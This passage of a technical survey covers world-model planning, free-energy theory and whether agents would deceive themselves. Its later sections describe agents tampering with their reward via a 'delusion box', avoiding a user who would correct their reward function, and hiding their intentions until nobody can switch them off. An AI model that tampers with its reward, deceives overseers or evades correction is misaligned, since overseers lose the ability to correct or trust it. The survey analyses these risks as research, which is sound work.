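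SCALE depends on a designer to choose which features of the true state matter. For Cube, these include the positions of the cube and the gripper. A robot that learns only from camera recordings wouldn't have this information.

Haidong Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, uses the order of events in the recordings instead. Sense defines the distance from latent state $x$ to latent state $y$ as

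$$d(x\to y)=\sum_i \max(0,\;y_i-x_i)$$

The distance from one latent state to another counts only the numbers that increase, so it can differ in the reverse direction. If an upright cup has latent state (0, 2) and a tipped cup has (1, 0), the distance is 1 for tipping the cup over and 2 for standing it up again.

To train the encoder, Sense takes an image and a batch of 256 candidates, one of which came later in the same recording. The loss is low if the encoder places that candidate closer to the image than the others. A constant encoder puts all the candidates at the same distance, so its loss is $\log 256$, or about 5.5, the same as guessing at random. Any encoder that places later states closer than average has a lower loss, and Hu proves that training can lower the loss by moving from a constant encoder toward such an encoder. Sense trains the predictor separately, on latent states that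 the predictor can't change.

Hu tested Sense in four small simulated environments, each with an event that the agent can't undo, such as a cup tipping over or a fall from a cliff. For the most distant goals, Sense failed in 0% of trials with the cup, 1% with the cliff, 4% in a box-pushing puzzle and 33% with a pendulum. Three other training methods, including LeWorldModel's, failed in 29% to 76% of trials across these environments. LeWorldModel's failure rate hardly changed when the planner received exact predictions from the true physics, with failures in 42% of cliff trials and 54% of cup trials, so its latent distance caused these failures.

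The starkest result came from an agent that looked only one step ahead and always moved to the latent state nearest the goal. When the direct route crossed the cliff, the agent never reached the goal with LeWorldModel and fell in 64% of runs. With Sense, it reached 87% of the goals and never fell. In Two-Room, where nothing is irreversible, the agent reached every goal with Sense and 91% with LeWorldModel.

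These environments are much simpler than a robot's surroundings, and the recordings came from random actions. Sense treats a state as close if the recorded agent often went there afterwards, so a place that is easy to reach deliberately will count as far away if random actions seldom reach it.

Fu and Ning (2026), in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, use a loss that encourages similar actions to change the latent state in similar directions, and opposite actions to change it in opposite directions. This makes good plans easier to find with few samples. When the planner tried 128 action sequences per round, success was up to 20 points higher than with LeWorldModel.

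### Whether the goal may change the encoder

All these planners keep the encoder fixed while they search. Suppose a planner could change it. The corridor robot is stuck in cell 3 behind a locked door, and its goal is cell 4. Its encoder outputs $wx$, where $x$ is the position measured from the middle of the corridor, so cells 3 and 4 have latent states $0.5w$ and $1.5w$. The goal cost is the squared difference, $w^2$.

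No action can lower this cost, but gradient training can lower it by shrinking $w$. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies $w$ by 0.8. After ten updates, $w$ has fallen from 1 to 0.11 and the cost from 1 to 0.01, while the robot is still in cell 3. An anti-collapse term would counteract the shrinking, but the gradient of the goal cost would still act to reduce $w$.

Designers of learning agents have long trained the encoder separately from the policy, mostly for practical reasons. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018), Nair and colleagues trained an encoder to compress and reconstruct images, then rewarded a robot for reducing the latent distance to a goal image. The reward trained the policy and not the encoder, so the policy could increase its reward only by changing what the camera saw. They wanted a reward that needed no hand-built measurements, and a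 supply of imagined goals for the robot to practise on. As a by-product, their design prevented the encoder from learning to increase the reward by representing different images as similar.

In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images*, Yarats and colleagues (2019) blocked a more direct way for an agent to raise its estimated reward by changing its own representation. Their agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward those actions will bring. Both use the same encoder. The actor is trained to raise the critic's estimate. If that training signal also reaches the encoder, it can raise the estimate by changing the representation the critic receives, without improving the action. They stopped the actor's signal from reaching the encoder because it made the agent perform worse. Their concern was stable and efficient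 learning, but the fix also removes the incentive to change the representation instead of the action.

The critic could still train the encoder, which is less dangerous because the critic has to match rewards that the encoder can't change.

Dreamer, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in *Dream to Control* (2020), first trains a world model on recorded images and rewards. It then holds the model fixed while a policy learns from imagined sequences of events. This lets the policy train on many sequences with little compute. It also prevents the policy from changing the model to make its imagined results look better, although the policy can still exploit errors already in the model.

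None of these three designs was chosen mainly to prevent self-serving representations, and separation alone doesn't prevent useless ones. LeWorldModel trains without any goal, but removing its Gaussian penalty still made it collapse. Useful training can also include information related to goals. SCALE and Sense both shape the encoder specifically for planning, but they compare its distances with simulator states or with the recorded order of events, which the encoder can't change. In the locked-door example, the encoder can move both the robot's latent state and the goal's.

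A policy can also affect an encoder through the data it collects. In Dreamer, no gradient from the policy reaches the model, but training alternates with gathering new experience, so the policy determines which situations the model learns from. If the policy rarely visits situations where the model is wrong, training has few chances to correct the error.

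## Agents that treat goals as predictions

Dreamer and LeWorldModel learn a world model first and then hold it fixed while a policy or a planner pursues the goal. Two other frameworks use a single objective for both pursuing goals and making predictions. In control as inference, the agent assumes that it will succeed and infers which actions would explain the success. In surprise minimisation, the agent's goals are predictions about itself, for example that it will soon have eaten. In both frameworks, either the agent's actions or changes to its model can remove a mismatch between goal and world.

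### Assuming success

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a yes-or-no variable $\mathcal O_t$ to the model at every time step. $\mathcal O_t=1$ means that the step was "optimal", and its probability depends on the reward:

$$p(\mathcal O_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)=e^{r(s_t,a_t)}$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so no reward can be above zero. Subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward ensures this without changing the agent's behaviour. The agent then treats $\mathcal O_t=1$ as observed at every step, including future ones, and infers its actions from that.

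Let $\beta_t(s,a)$ be the probability that every step from $t$ onwards is optimal if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The current step is optimal with probability $e^{r(s,a)}$, and the chance for the remaining steps is an average over the possible next states $s'$:

$$\beta_t(s,a)=e^{r(s,a)}\;\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\beta_{t+1}(s')\big]$$

Writing $Q$ for the logarithm of $\beta_t(s,a)$ and $V$ for the logarithm of $\beta_{t+1}(s')$ gives

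$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log \mathbb E_{s'}\big[e^{V(s')}\big]$$

The logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving $r+V$ as in ordinary value learning, only if the action has one possible outcome.

Suppose an agent can take a sure 5, or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.1 on average, but its score is

$$\log\big(0.01\,e^{10}+0.99\,e^{0}\big)\approx 5.4$$

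The gamble has a higher $Q$ than the sure 5. The agent chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^Q$, so it gambles about 60% of the time. Levine notes that a single very good outcome can dominate this formula even when terrible outcomes are more likely.

The gamble scores so well because assuming success changes the agent's beliefs about its luck as well as its choice of action. By Bayes' rule, the probability of winning, given that the agent gambled and the result was "optimal", is

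$$\frac{0.01\,e^{10}}{0.01\,e^{10}+0.99}\approx 0.996$$

Levine describes this as an agent that assumes it can partly control the dynamics but is penalized for departing from the true ones. Here the inflated belief raises the expected payoff to 9.96, and the penalty for moving from 1% to 99.6% is 4.56, leaving a score of 5.4. The penalty can't exceed $\log 100$, or about 4.6, however large the prize is. The gamble would score about 15.4 against 10 if both payoffs doubled, but 0.9 against 2.5 if both halved, in which case the agent would usually take the sure payoff.

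### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's repair requires the inferred dynamics and starting state to match the true ones, so that inference can change only the actions. The formula becomes

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb E_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

The gamble now scores 0.1, and the agent chooses it less than 1% of the time. Levine shows that this is still a form of approximate inference. The method searches the futures that the agent can produce through its actions alone for the closest match to the success-conditioned future.

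The optimistic formula distorts the model but doesn't coarsen it. Winning and losing remain separate states, and the agent still stores the correct 1% probability of winning. The error appears only when the agent plans, so more experience with the gamble wouldn't remove it. Conditioning on success also can't make an impossible outcome possible, and Brunnermeier and Parker's optimistic agents have the same limit.

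Coarsening can get around the repair. If the state map merges winning and losing, the gamble leads to the merged state with probability 1. This prediction is true, so holding the dynamics fixed does not change it. The gamble's score then depends on the merging rule, and the any-member rule gives it 10 with no penalty.

The optimistic formula can also serve as a merging rule that favours the best member. For the corridor robot that merged all four cells, it gives $\log((e+3)/4)$, or about 0.36, compared with 0.25 for the even average and 1 for the any-member rule.

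### Surprise and free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle holds that living things perceive, learn and act in ways that keep their surprise low. Surprise here means $-\ln p(o\mid m)$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model $m$ gives to an observation $o$. It is usually too hard to compute directly, so the theory uses an upper bound called free energy. *Brain activity and cognition* (2015) writes it as surprise plus a divergence, which in the present notation is

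$$F=-\ln p(o\mid m)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o,m)\big]$$

Here $q(s)$ is the agent's current belief about the hidden state $s$. The divergence measures how far this belief is from the one that Bayes' rule would give, and it is never negative.

Suppose the corridor robot is in cell 3, but its model gives a 90% chance that it is in cell 4 and a 10% chance that it is in cell 3. Its camera, which reads the right number 90% of the time, reads 3.

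| What changes | Free energy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.08 |
| The robot updates its belief to 50% for each cell | 1.71 |
| The robot steps into cell 4, sees a 4 and updates its belief | 0.20 |
| The robot stays in cell 3, and its model now gives that cell 90% | 0.20 |

Updating the belief can remove only the divergence. To lower the surprise, the robot must act or its model must change, and a given reduction in surprise gets the same score either way.

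Coarsening the observations would reduce surprise even further. If the robot treats a 3 and a 4 as the same reading, that reading has probability 1 and the surprise is 0. A merged observation is always at least as probable as any of its members, so merging observations never increases surprise.

Merging hidden states is different, because the model still has to predict the original observations. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) gives an equivalent formula that shows the trade-off:

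$$F=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\big]-\mathbb E_{q}\big[\ln p(o\mid s)\big]$$

The first term, complexity, measures how far the evidence has moved the belief from its starting point. The second, accuracy, measures how well the hidden state predicts the observation. Suppose the robot has a perfect camera and spends equal time in each cell. A one-state model has no complexity, but its surprise averages $\ln 4$, or 1.39, per image. A four-state model that accounts for the robot's steps can predict every image. Free energy therefore penalises a model that cannot tell the cells apart, as long as the score uses the raw images.

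### The dark room

If organisms minimise surprise, it seems they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss this objection through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

Friston, the physicist, replies that the objection depends on confusing two quantities. Sensations in a dark room vary little, so their entropy, $H(s)$, is low. But the theory concerns $H(s\mid m)$, the average surprise under the agent's own model. An animal that evolved to forage has a model that gives high probability to food and movement, so it finds darkness surprising. Friston and colleagues add that some animals live in caves and find a dark room unsurprising.

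For example, suppose a model gives darkness a probability of 1% in any minute and divides the other 99% equally among 50 lit scenes. Darkness has a surprise of 4.6, and each lit scene has a surprise of 3.9. The agent therefore lowers its surprise by leaving the unchanging dark room for the constantly changing lit world.

Thornton, an information theorist, objects that this makes surprise depend on how the agent interprets what it sees. A spectator who comes for football and finds the players running around the edge of the pitch can reduce the surprise by deciding that it is an athletics meeting. Thornton also imagines robot cameramen that all minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink elephant appears on the pitch, a robot that uses only the statistics of the image sees one more blob in an image made of blobs, so it is hardly surprised and does nothing. Another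 robot, which has a humanlike understanding of football, recognises the elephant and flees.

The blob-watching robot is close to an agent with a coarse model, since its surprise doesn't depend on whether it is seeing an elephant or a patch of colour. Friston replies that models compete, and that evolution or a designer will select the one with the lowest average free energy in its environment. The philosopher Clark asks what determines the environment and the averaging period. Survival provides an outside test for animals, because an animal that ignores its hunger will die however well it predicts the hunger, but a robot that someone else keeps charged doesn't face this test.

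### The objection renewed

In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) argue that the need for food doesn't solve the problem, because hunger is predictable. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that someone lying in the dark could easily predict getting hungrier and then dying. They also doubt that curiosity explains everything people do outside dark rooms, such as riding rollercoasters and reading poetry.

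They accept that an agent will leave a dark room if it predicts that it won't linger there. But they argue that this explanation is either false or trivial, since the theory could explain any behaviour by adding a prediction of it. They compare the explanation to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that "reinforcement" has no explanatory value if it can be used to explain any behaviour.

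Sun and Firestone also ask why an agent would act to make a prediction true when it could revise the prediction instead, which is the question that matters most for coarsening. A thirsty agent that wrongly predicts it is drinking can correct the error by finding water or by predicting that it won't drink, and the second is often easier. People revise the prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty" when the water is unsafe or when they are fasting, so the problem can't be solved for them by making that prediction impossible to revise. Adding an exception for each case would turn the prediction into a description of behaviour after the fact. Klein sided with Sun and Firestone, arguing that a theory of the brain has to describe how brains actually work, within their limits of space, speed and energy.

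In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) reply that agents hold some optimistic predictions with high precision, or confidence. Evolution fixes some of these, such as the prediction of adequate blood sugar, while habit and social learning produce others. A hunger striker's political expectations can temporarily have higher precision than the body's hunger signals. Precise predictions about the body's movements lead to action. The model also includes expectations about when to act and when to update.

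Suppose a robot's goal is encoded as a prediction that its battery level is 80%, and its gauge reads 40%. If the prediction has nine times the precision of the gauge, the combined belief is 76%. The gauge reading is 36 points below this belief, and charging would close the gap. If the gauge has nine times the precision of the prediction, the belief drops to 44%, and most of the mismatch disappears without any charging. High precision in the prediction therefore keeps the gauge reading from overriding the goal, but it also makes the robot overestimate its battery level until it has charged.

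Van de Cruys and colleagues accept that goals can turn into beliefs. Their example is a child who sees herself as brilliant at maths, finds out that she isn't and revises her expectations. This may be sensible for a child with an unrealistic ambition, but it would be a failure in a robot whose designer wanted the battery charged.

In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) use planning to explain why an agent that minimises surprise might leave a dark room. To keep surprise low over a long period, the agent should minimise expected free energy, which covers future actions and observations. This favours fulfilling its prior beliefs, but also information gain, the amount by which new observations should change its beliefs. The agent may therefore accept more surprise for a while to learn about the world. They concede that their approach may not explain the details of rollercoaster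 riding or poetry reading, and describe the free-energy principle as a framework for generating hypotheses rather than a testable hypothesis.

### When the agent learns its model

These replies are weaker if the model that makes darkness surprising can learn from darkness. Suppose the model with 50 lit scenes gets its probabilities by counting 100 earlier minutes, one of them dark. A jammed door then keeps the agent in the dark for ten minutes. The probability of darkness rises to 11 in 110, so its surprise falls from 4.6 to 2.3. The surprise of each lit scene rises to 4.0, so when the door opens, staying in the dark is less surprising than leaving.

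More past experience only delays this. If the counts came from 100,000 minutes in the same proportions, darkness would become the less surprising option after a little over 16 hours. The agent will keep preferring light indefinitely only if some part of its model does not learn from experience.

Standard active inference, the branch of the theory that deals with planning and action, represents rewards as a fixed probability distribution over desired outcomes, which inference doesn't update (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026, *What Information Buys in Active Inference*). *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* shows that minimum free energy requires only a good fit between the model and the world unless the agent has such preferences, in which case the agent must also bring about what it prefers.

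Fixed preferences solve the problem in this example, but they do so by treating the goal differently from an ordinary belief. Van de Cruys and colleagues say goals and beliefs are not essentially different. If so, the agent can abandon a goal through learning, as the child did. If the preferences can't change, the agent has something much like an ordinary reward function. This is a bigger problem for anyone using the theory to design an agent than for the theory as an account of people, whose goals do change.

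Seth and colleagues' information gain doesn't depend on fixed preferences, but it shrinks as the agent learns. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that the information an agent expects to gain about an action's consequences falls at least as fast as 1 divided by the number of times it has tried the action. The error in its value estimates falls more slowly, as 1 divided by the square root of that number. After 10,000 tries, the error may still be around 1% of its original size, while the information gain is around 0.01% of its own. In some environments, an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action will therefore stop exploring too early and may never return to the best action. Taking the square root of the information gain and scaling it suitably corrects this.

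Information gain also depends on the agent's own model. If the agent maps a dark room and a kitchen to the same internal state, it expects to learn nothing by finding out which one it is in.

### Learning an abstraction by predicting its own labels

Kandemir and Çelikok also study agents that choose their own state map from a set of candidates. One version scores each map by how well it predicts the internal states that it assigns. Like a JEPA, this version has no decoder and never has to predict raw observations.

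The proof uses an environment with a start state, two middle states and a rewarding final state. Action *a* has a small chance of reaching the final state from the first middle state, as does action *b* from the second. Every other move leads to one of the two middle states at random, and the agent stays in the final state once it gets there.

The correct map keeps the middle states separate, but a coarser candidate map merges them, even though they require different actions. Whenever the agent reaches a middle state, the correct map has to predict a coin flip, which adds a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The coarse map avoids this loss because it gives both results the same label. Apart from a fixed allowance for chance, its score lead grows by at least 0.44 per episode.

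An agent that adopts the coarse map can't tell which middle state it is in, so it can't reliably choose the right action. Better exploration doesn't help, because it also has to use the merged state. The resulting labels fit the coarse model exactly, so no test of those labels alone can reveal the mistake. Requiring the agent to predict rewards too doesn't help, since both maps predict them perfectly.

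The coarse map also passes the usual tests for collapse because it still has three labels. Kandemir and Çelikok note that the anti-collapse terms in JEPAs therefore don't rule it out.

The theorem guarantees that the agent's losses grow in proportion to the number of episodes, but the guarantee applies only after about 28,000 episodes, assuming ten steps per episode, a million episodes and 95% confidence. It shows that self-prediction can favour a harmful merger indefinitely. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because the environment is built to produce the failure. The agent chooses the coarse map purely for its predictability, not to make itself look successful.

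Standard active inference avoids this failure because every candidate has to predict the same raw observations. Its predictions, averaged over the candidates, are almost as good as those of the correct map, with a total shortfall of at most $\ln 2$ when there are two candidates. But it has another weakness, which is that it drives agents to learn which observations each internal state produces even when the differences don't matter.

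In the example, one action leads to a single state worth 0.5, and another leads to one of many states that look different but are all worth slightly less. An agent that gives reward a low enough weight prefers the worse action while there are new appearances to see, even if it already knows the correct map, its transitions and the rewards. With 1,002 states, the theorem guarantees that the agent's losses keep growing for the first 500 episodes.

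Kandemir and Çelikok recommend selecting maps by how well they predict value, because all the candidates can then be judged on the same target. An existing algorithm called GOLF does this, and its average loss per episode shrinks towards zero in environments where one of the candidate maps is correct and determines the reward. Maps could also be scored by how much information the current label and action give about the next label. A coarser version of the correct map never scores higher than the correct map itself, but this method has no guarantee about the agent's losses.

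### Avoiding surprise and seeking it

Reinforcement-learning researchers have built agents that avoid surprise and others that seek it. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) rewards agents for reaching states similar to those they have already visited in the same episode. The reward is the logarithm of the current state's probability under a simple model of the earlier states. This works best in unstable environments, where doing nothing leads to constant change. In Tetris, for example, the blocks pile up unless the player clears rows. Without a task-specific reward, SMiRL agents learned to play Tetris and the shooting game Doom, and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling.

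In *Curiosity-Driven Exploration by Self-Supervised Prediction*, by contrast, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) rewarded an agent for reaching states whose features it predicted badly. They learned the features by training a network to guess which action the agent had taken between two successive states, so that irrelevant noise wouldn't attract the agent.

Blurring the features has opposite effects on these two rewards. Suppose the corridor robot spends equal time in each cell and the lamp flickers at random. The table gives the average reward per step, using log probabilities for both agents so the rewards are comparable. The untrained predictor gives every internal state the same probability, and the trained one predicts as well as the state map allows.

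| State map | SMiRL reward | Curiosity reward, untrained predictor | Curiosity reward, trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell and lamp | −2.08 | 2.08 | 0.69 |
| Cell only | −1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Everything merged | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A SMiRL agent whose state map merges all states into one gets the highest possible reward whatever it does, so it has no reason to clear rows in Tetris or keep its balance. A curious agent with the same map gets no reward for anything. If the reward could change the state map, neither agent would settle on the map that records only the cell. The reward would push SMiRL towards merging all states and the curious agent towards tracking the lamp, which never becomes predictable.

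With continuous features, rescaling can change the reward even if no states merge. Shrinking every feature by a factor of ten raises SMiRL's log probability by 2.3 per feature. Enlarging every feature by a factor of ten multiplies a curious agent's squared prediction error by 100.

Both methods therefore need features that come from something other than the reward. Some of SMiRL's experiments use an encoder trained to reconstruct its input. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of features for curious agents across 54 environments. Features from a random network that never changes worked well in many games, but learned features transferred better to new levels of Super Mario Bros. A fixed network can't adapt to raise the reward, but it doesn't filter out noise either. When Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze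 and let the agent change the channel at random, the agent made much slower progress towards the goal.

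## Whether a planning agent would choose to deceive itself

In most of the systems described so far, training produced the coarse state map without any agent weighing the result. A planning agent compares possible futures before it acts, so it might foresee that a coarser world model would raise its score, and choose to coarsen its own. Whether it would deceive itself in this way depends on what it values and on which model it uses to judge its own future.

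### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave idealised agents a "delusion box" that can alter the environment's output before it reaches them. As part of each action, the agent sends the box a small program that turns the real observation into the one the agent will receive. At first the box changes nothing. A program that turned all observations into the same one would coarsen the agent's view completely.

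A reinforcement-learning agent gets its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. But it may not be sure that the box exists. Let $P$ be its probability that there is a box, and $r$ the average reward it expects if there is one and it doesn't use it. Hibbard restates Ring and Orseau's argument as two bounds on the value of each choice:

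$$v_{\text{box}}\ge P,\qquad v_{\text{no box}}\le rP+(1-P)$$

Trying to use the box yields 1 if it exists and at least 0 if it doesn't. Leaving it alone yields $r$ if it exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. The agent is therefore certain to prefer the box once $P$ exceeds $rP+1-P$, which means

$$P>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

The threshold is two thirds when the ordinary reward is 0.5, and about 0.91 when it is 0.9. The agent may switch at a lower probability, because the bound assumes that an honest agent would receive the maximum reward in a world without a box. If an honest agent received 0.5 there too, any probability above 0.5 would be enough. The agent can also explore, so if the box exists, $P$ can rise as close to 1 as necessary.

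Ring and Orseau make a similar argument for an agent that wants to reach a goal quickly and judges success by its observations. In their set-up, the value of success halves with every step of delay. Suppose the corridor robot is in cell 1 and its goal is to see a painted 4. Walking takes three steps and is worth 1/8. Using the box, which could show it a 4 after one step, is worth $P/2$. The robot uses the box if $P$ is above 1/4.

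An agent that wants to predict its observations also uses the box, to feed itself a predictable sequence. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge by trying to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. The box's output contains nothing new about the world behind it, so the best version of this agent doesn't use the box all the time.

The reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of its observation intact, so it can still observe the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, and can then no longer observe the world.

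An agent that cannot observe its environment accurately is in danger if something there can rewrite its program. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case of this kind, the best reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. It has already secured the maximum reward and has to protect its supply, which requires accurate information about threats. Tampering with a reward can therefore give an agent a reason to keep its world model accurate. Ring and Orseau call most of their results "arguments" rather than proofs.

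### Utility defined on a learned model

Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility in two steps. The agent first finds the most probable model $q$ of its environment, given its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then scores the hidden states $z$ of that model, weighted by their probabilities:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

The agent now uses observations as evidence about $z$ instead of scoring them directly. Because the history includes the agent's own actions, the model can discount any observation that the agent made the box produce.

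Hibbard describes an environment with three on-off variables that follow a fixed pattern, except for a 1% chance at each step that one of them is reversed. The agent sees two of the variables and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite both observations, which gives it a simple delusion box. With the box off, it can always guess right, because the third variable matches the previous value of one it can see. If it turns the box on, it can no longer see reversals, and after 70 steps its best guess is right only about 72% of the time. It therefore leaves the box off, as the value-of-information result would suggest.

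In Hibbard's other example, using the box permanently lowers the agent's average utility from 0.875 to 0.5. These are only two examples, and both goals directly reward accurate guesses. Hibbard also notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. It then has no reason to keep the box off or to turn it on.

The proposal moves the weak point from the sensors to the model. The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer to the model's variables directly. Hibbard suggests that they instead use descriptions, such as a person's name, address and photographs, which the agent matches to its learned model. This match can fail, for example if the corridor robot's model merges cells 3 and 4. The nearest match for "cell 4" is then the merged state, so the robot counts reaching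 cell 3 as a success, even though it never chose to deceive itself.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the scheme needs an accurate model, but replies that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This reply is good for gross errors but weaker for a merger like the robot's, which could leave an agent competent at everything except telling whether it has reached its goal.

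Hibbard also asks whether an agent would rewrite itself to get utility from the box. In the proof, the agent changes its program only if the new one scores strictly higher by its present utility function. The present program already picks the best available actions by that standard, so the agent never switches. The proof assumes that future utility loses value at a constant rate and that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program.

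The agent selects its environment model by how well each candidate explains its history, not by how much utility each would bring. This prevents self-blurring. An agent that chose the model predicting the most utility would have no such protection.

### Scoring the future with today's model

Everitt and colleagues point out that such belief-based rewards have a difficulty, because the reward function takes the agent's belief state as input and different predictive models can encode the same belief differently. For example, if an agent is 90% sure that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2, one model might encode this as the list of probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9).

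Suppose the reward function returns the first number in the list. Replacing one model with the other would then change the reward from 0.9 to 0.1, although neither the world nor the agent's confidence has changed. After the replacement, the agent would also start working towards the opposite outcome.

This swap loses no information, so it isn't a coarsening, but an agent can exploit the same weakness by coarsening its model. If the new model merges the two states and puts the merged state first, the belief state is always (1, 0), and the reward is 1 whatever happens.

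Whether an agent would choose such a change depends on how it scores the future. Suppose the corridor robot is in cell 3 and its goal is cell 4. It can merge the two cells without a penalty, and the reward function then treats the merged state as success. After the merge, the robot either steps right, which lowers its score by 0.1, or stays where it is.

| How the robot scores the future | Keep the model | Merge the cells | Choice |
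|---|---|---|---|
| With whatever model it will have then | 0.9 | 1 | Merge |
| With its present model, allowing for how the change would affect its later actions | 0.9 | 0 | Keep |
| With its present model, assuming its later actions will follow that model too | 0.9 | 0.9 | No preference |

After a merger, the robot would believe it had already succeeded and would stay put. A robot that scores this future with its later model counts it as a full success, while one that uses its present model predicts that it will be standing in cell 3 and scores it 0.

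Everitt and colleagues recommend that agents use their present model, and they consider two kinds of agent that do. An agent that takes changes to itself into account may have an incentive to preserve its predictive model, because a later self with a different model might work against its present aims. An agent that ignores such changes plans as if its present model would guide all its later actions, so it has no incentive to alter or protect its future model.

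An agent's motive to preserve its model could also lead it to resist further training that would improve the model. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the corresponding problem for reward functions in a small grid of rocks and diamonds. The agent's reward function wrongly rewards collecting rocks until the agent meets a user, who corrects the function. An agent that takes future changes into account avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that ignores them doesn't avoid the user, so its reward function is corrected and it collects diamonds. However, an agent that ignores changes would also do nothing to prevent an accidental merger.

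These results about predictive models assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A robot whose smaller model saved battery power would break the privacy condition, and might then have a reason unrelated to its score to merge states. The analysis also assumes distinct time steps, well-defined actions and observations, and an agent that plans by the stated rule.

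Even if the agent leaves its model alone, the reward function may reward the wrong belief states. A belief state might be the internal state of a neural network, which is a long list of unlabeled numbers. If the reward function wrongly classifies some of these states as success, the agent can earn reward by getting into situations that produce them. Everitt and colleagues point out that the link between the world and the belief states at least stays stable, so designers could in principle learn to interpret the states.

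The belief state also has to contain the relevant facts. In the version of the grid where the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its lens, it can also remove the pictures. The agent may therefore see the real diamonds again, so training a model to predict future observations rewards keeping track of them. If the agent could never observe anything that revealed whether a diamond was real, training would not reward representing the difference.

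### An agent that values the reward itself

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) makes the strongest case that an agent would tamper with its reward. A real system's reward is a number in a computer's memory, and a capable agent may be able to access that computer. The usual theory of reinforcement learning excludes this possibility by placing the source of reward outside the environment, where the agent can't change it.

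During training, an agent receives a high reward when it completes the task. An agent that wants reward therefore behaves like one that wants to complete tasks, until it can set the reward itself. It can then give itself the maximum at every step, even when it can't do the task. Bengio and colleagues argue that, for an agent motivated by reward, tampering is the correct conclusion to draw from its training. They compare such an agent to a bear cub that performs tricks for fish. Once the cub is a full-grown grizzly, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands.

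They also expect such an agent to behave well and hide its intentions until nobody can stop it, because humans who noticed the tampering might switch it off.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that this incentive exists in a simple case. Suppose an agent can always tamper for the maximum reward of 1, while honest work yields at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$. If the agent works honestly for even one step and tampers from then on, it loses at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$ compared with tampering from the start. This holds however much the agent values the future, because its objective doesn't include the task the designers wanted.

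This argument is compatible with those of Hibbard and of Everitt and colleagues, because they designed their agents to maximise something else. It is also a better argument for tampering than for self-deception. An agent that wants a number in memory needs an accurate world model to find the number, change it and keep the computer running. If it can overwrite the number directly, blurring its model would only make that harder.

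Blurring its world model becomes attractive to an agent if its score is computed from its internal state and it can't raise the score any other way. Even then, the best plan would be to blur only the part of the model used to compute the reward and keep a detailed copy for planning. Deimen and Rivera Mora's two-part agent has roughly this structure, with one part judging the evidence correctly and choosing what the other believes.

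### What training makes an agent want

An agent that judges plans by what it wants now has good reason to reject self-deception. Hibbard explains in these terms why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. He cares about his health and his wife now, and his model of the world predicts that addiction would make him stop. The pleasure he would feel as an addict doesn't make up for this.

Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, extends the argument to agents that learn what they want from rewards. He describes such an agent as a planner with desires, plus a simple mechanism that edits them whenever a reward is higher or lower than expected. The reward is an event in the world, but the desires are attached to concepts in the planner's world model, so the planner might want sweets, friendship or a finished task without wanting the reward signal that produced those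 desires.

One of Byrnes's reasons is that the first concept to predict a reward tends to keep the credit for it. If eating a sweet brings a reward of 1 and the agent has learned to expect 1, the prediction error, which drives learning, is 0. If the agent later discovers that the reward arrives as a signal in its own hardware, the signal also predicts the reward, but there is no error left to make the signal desirable. Learning may also mainly credit whatever the agent was thinking about just before an unexpected reward, and the signal arrives too late for that.

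These are only tendencies, and Byrnes allows that the agent may assign some credit to the reward signal itself. He distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, where the agent wants more reward, all else being equal, from a strong one, where reward is all it cares about. He expects the weak drive to be the more likely problem. An agent with a weak drive would weigh tampering with its reward against its other desires, as most people weigh pleasure against theirs.

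The grizzly analogy assumes an answer to this question, because a bear wants fish from the start and never cares about the trainer's wishes. If a trained network wants reward the way a bear wants fish, Bengio and colleagues are right about what a capable network would do. But learning that a number in memory lay behind all its past successes doesn't by itself make an agent want that number.

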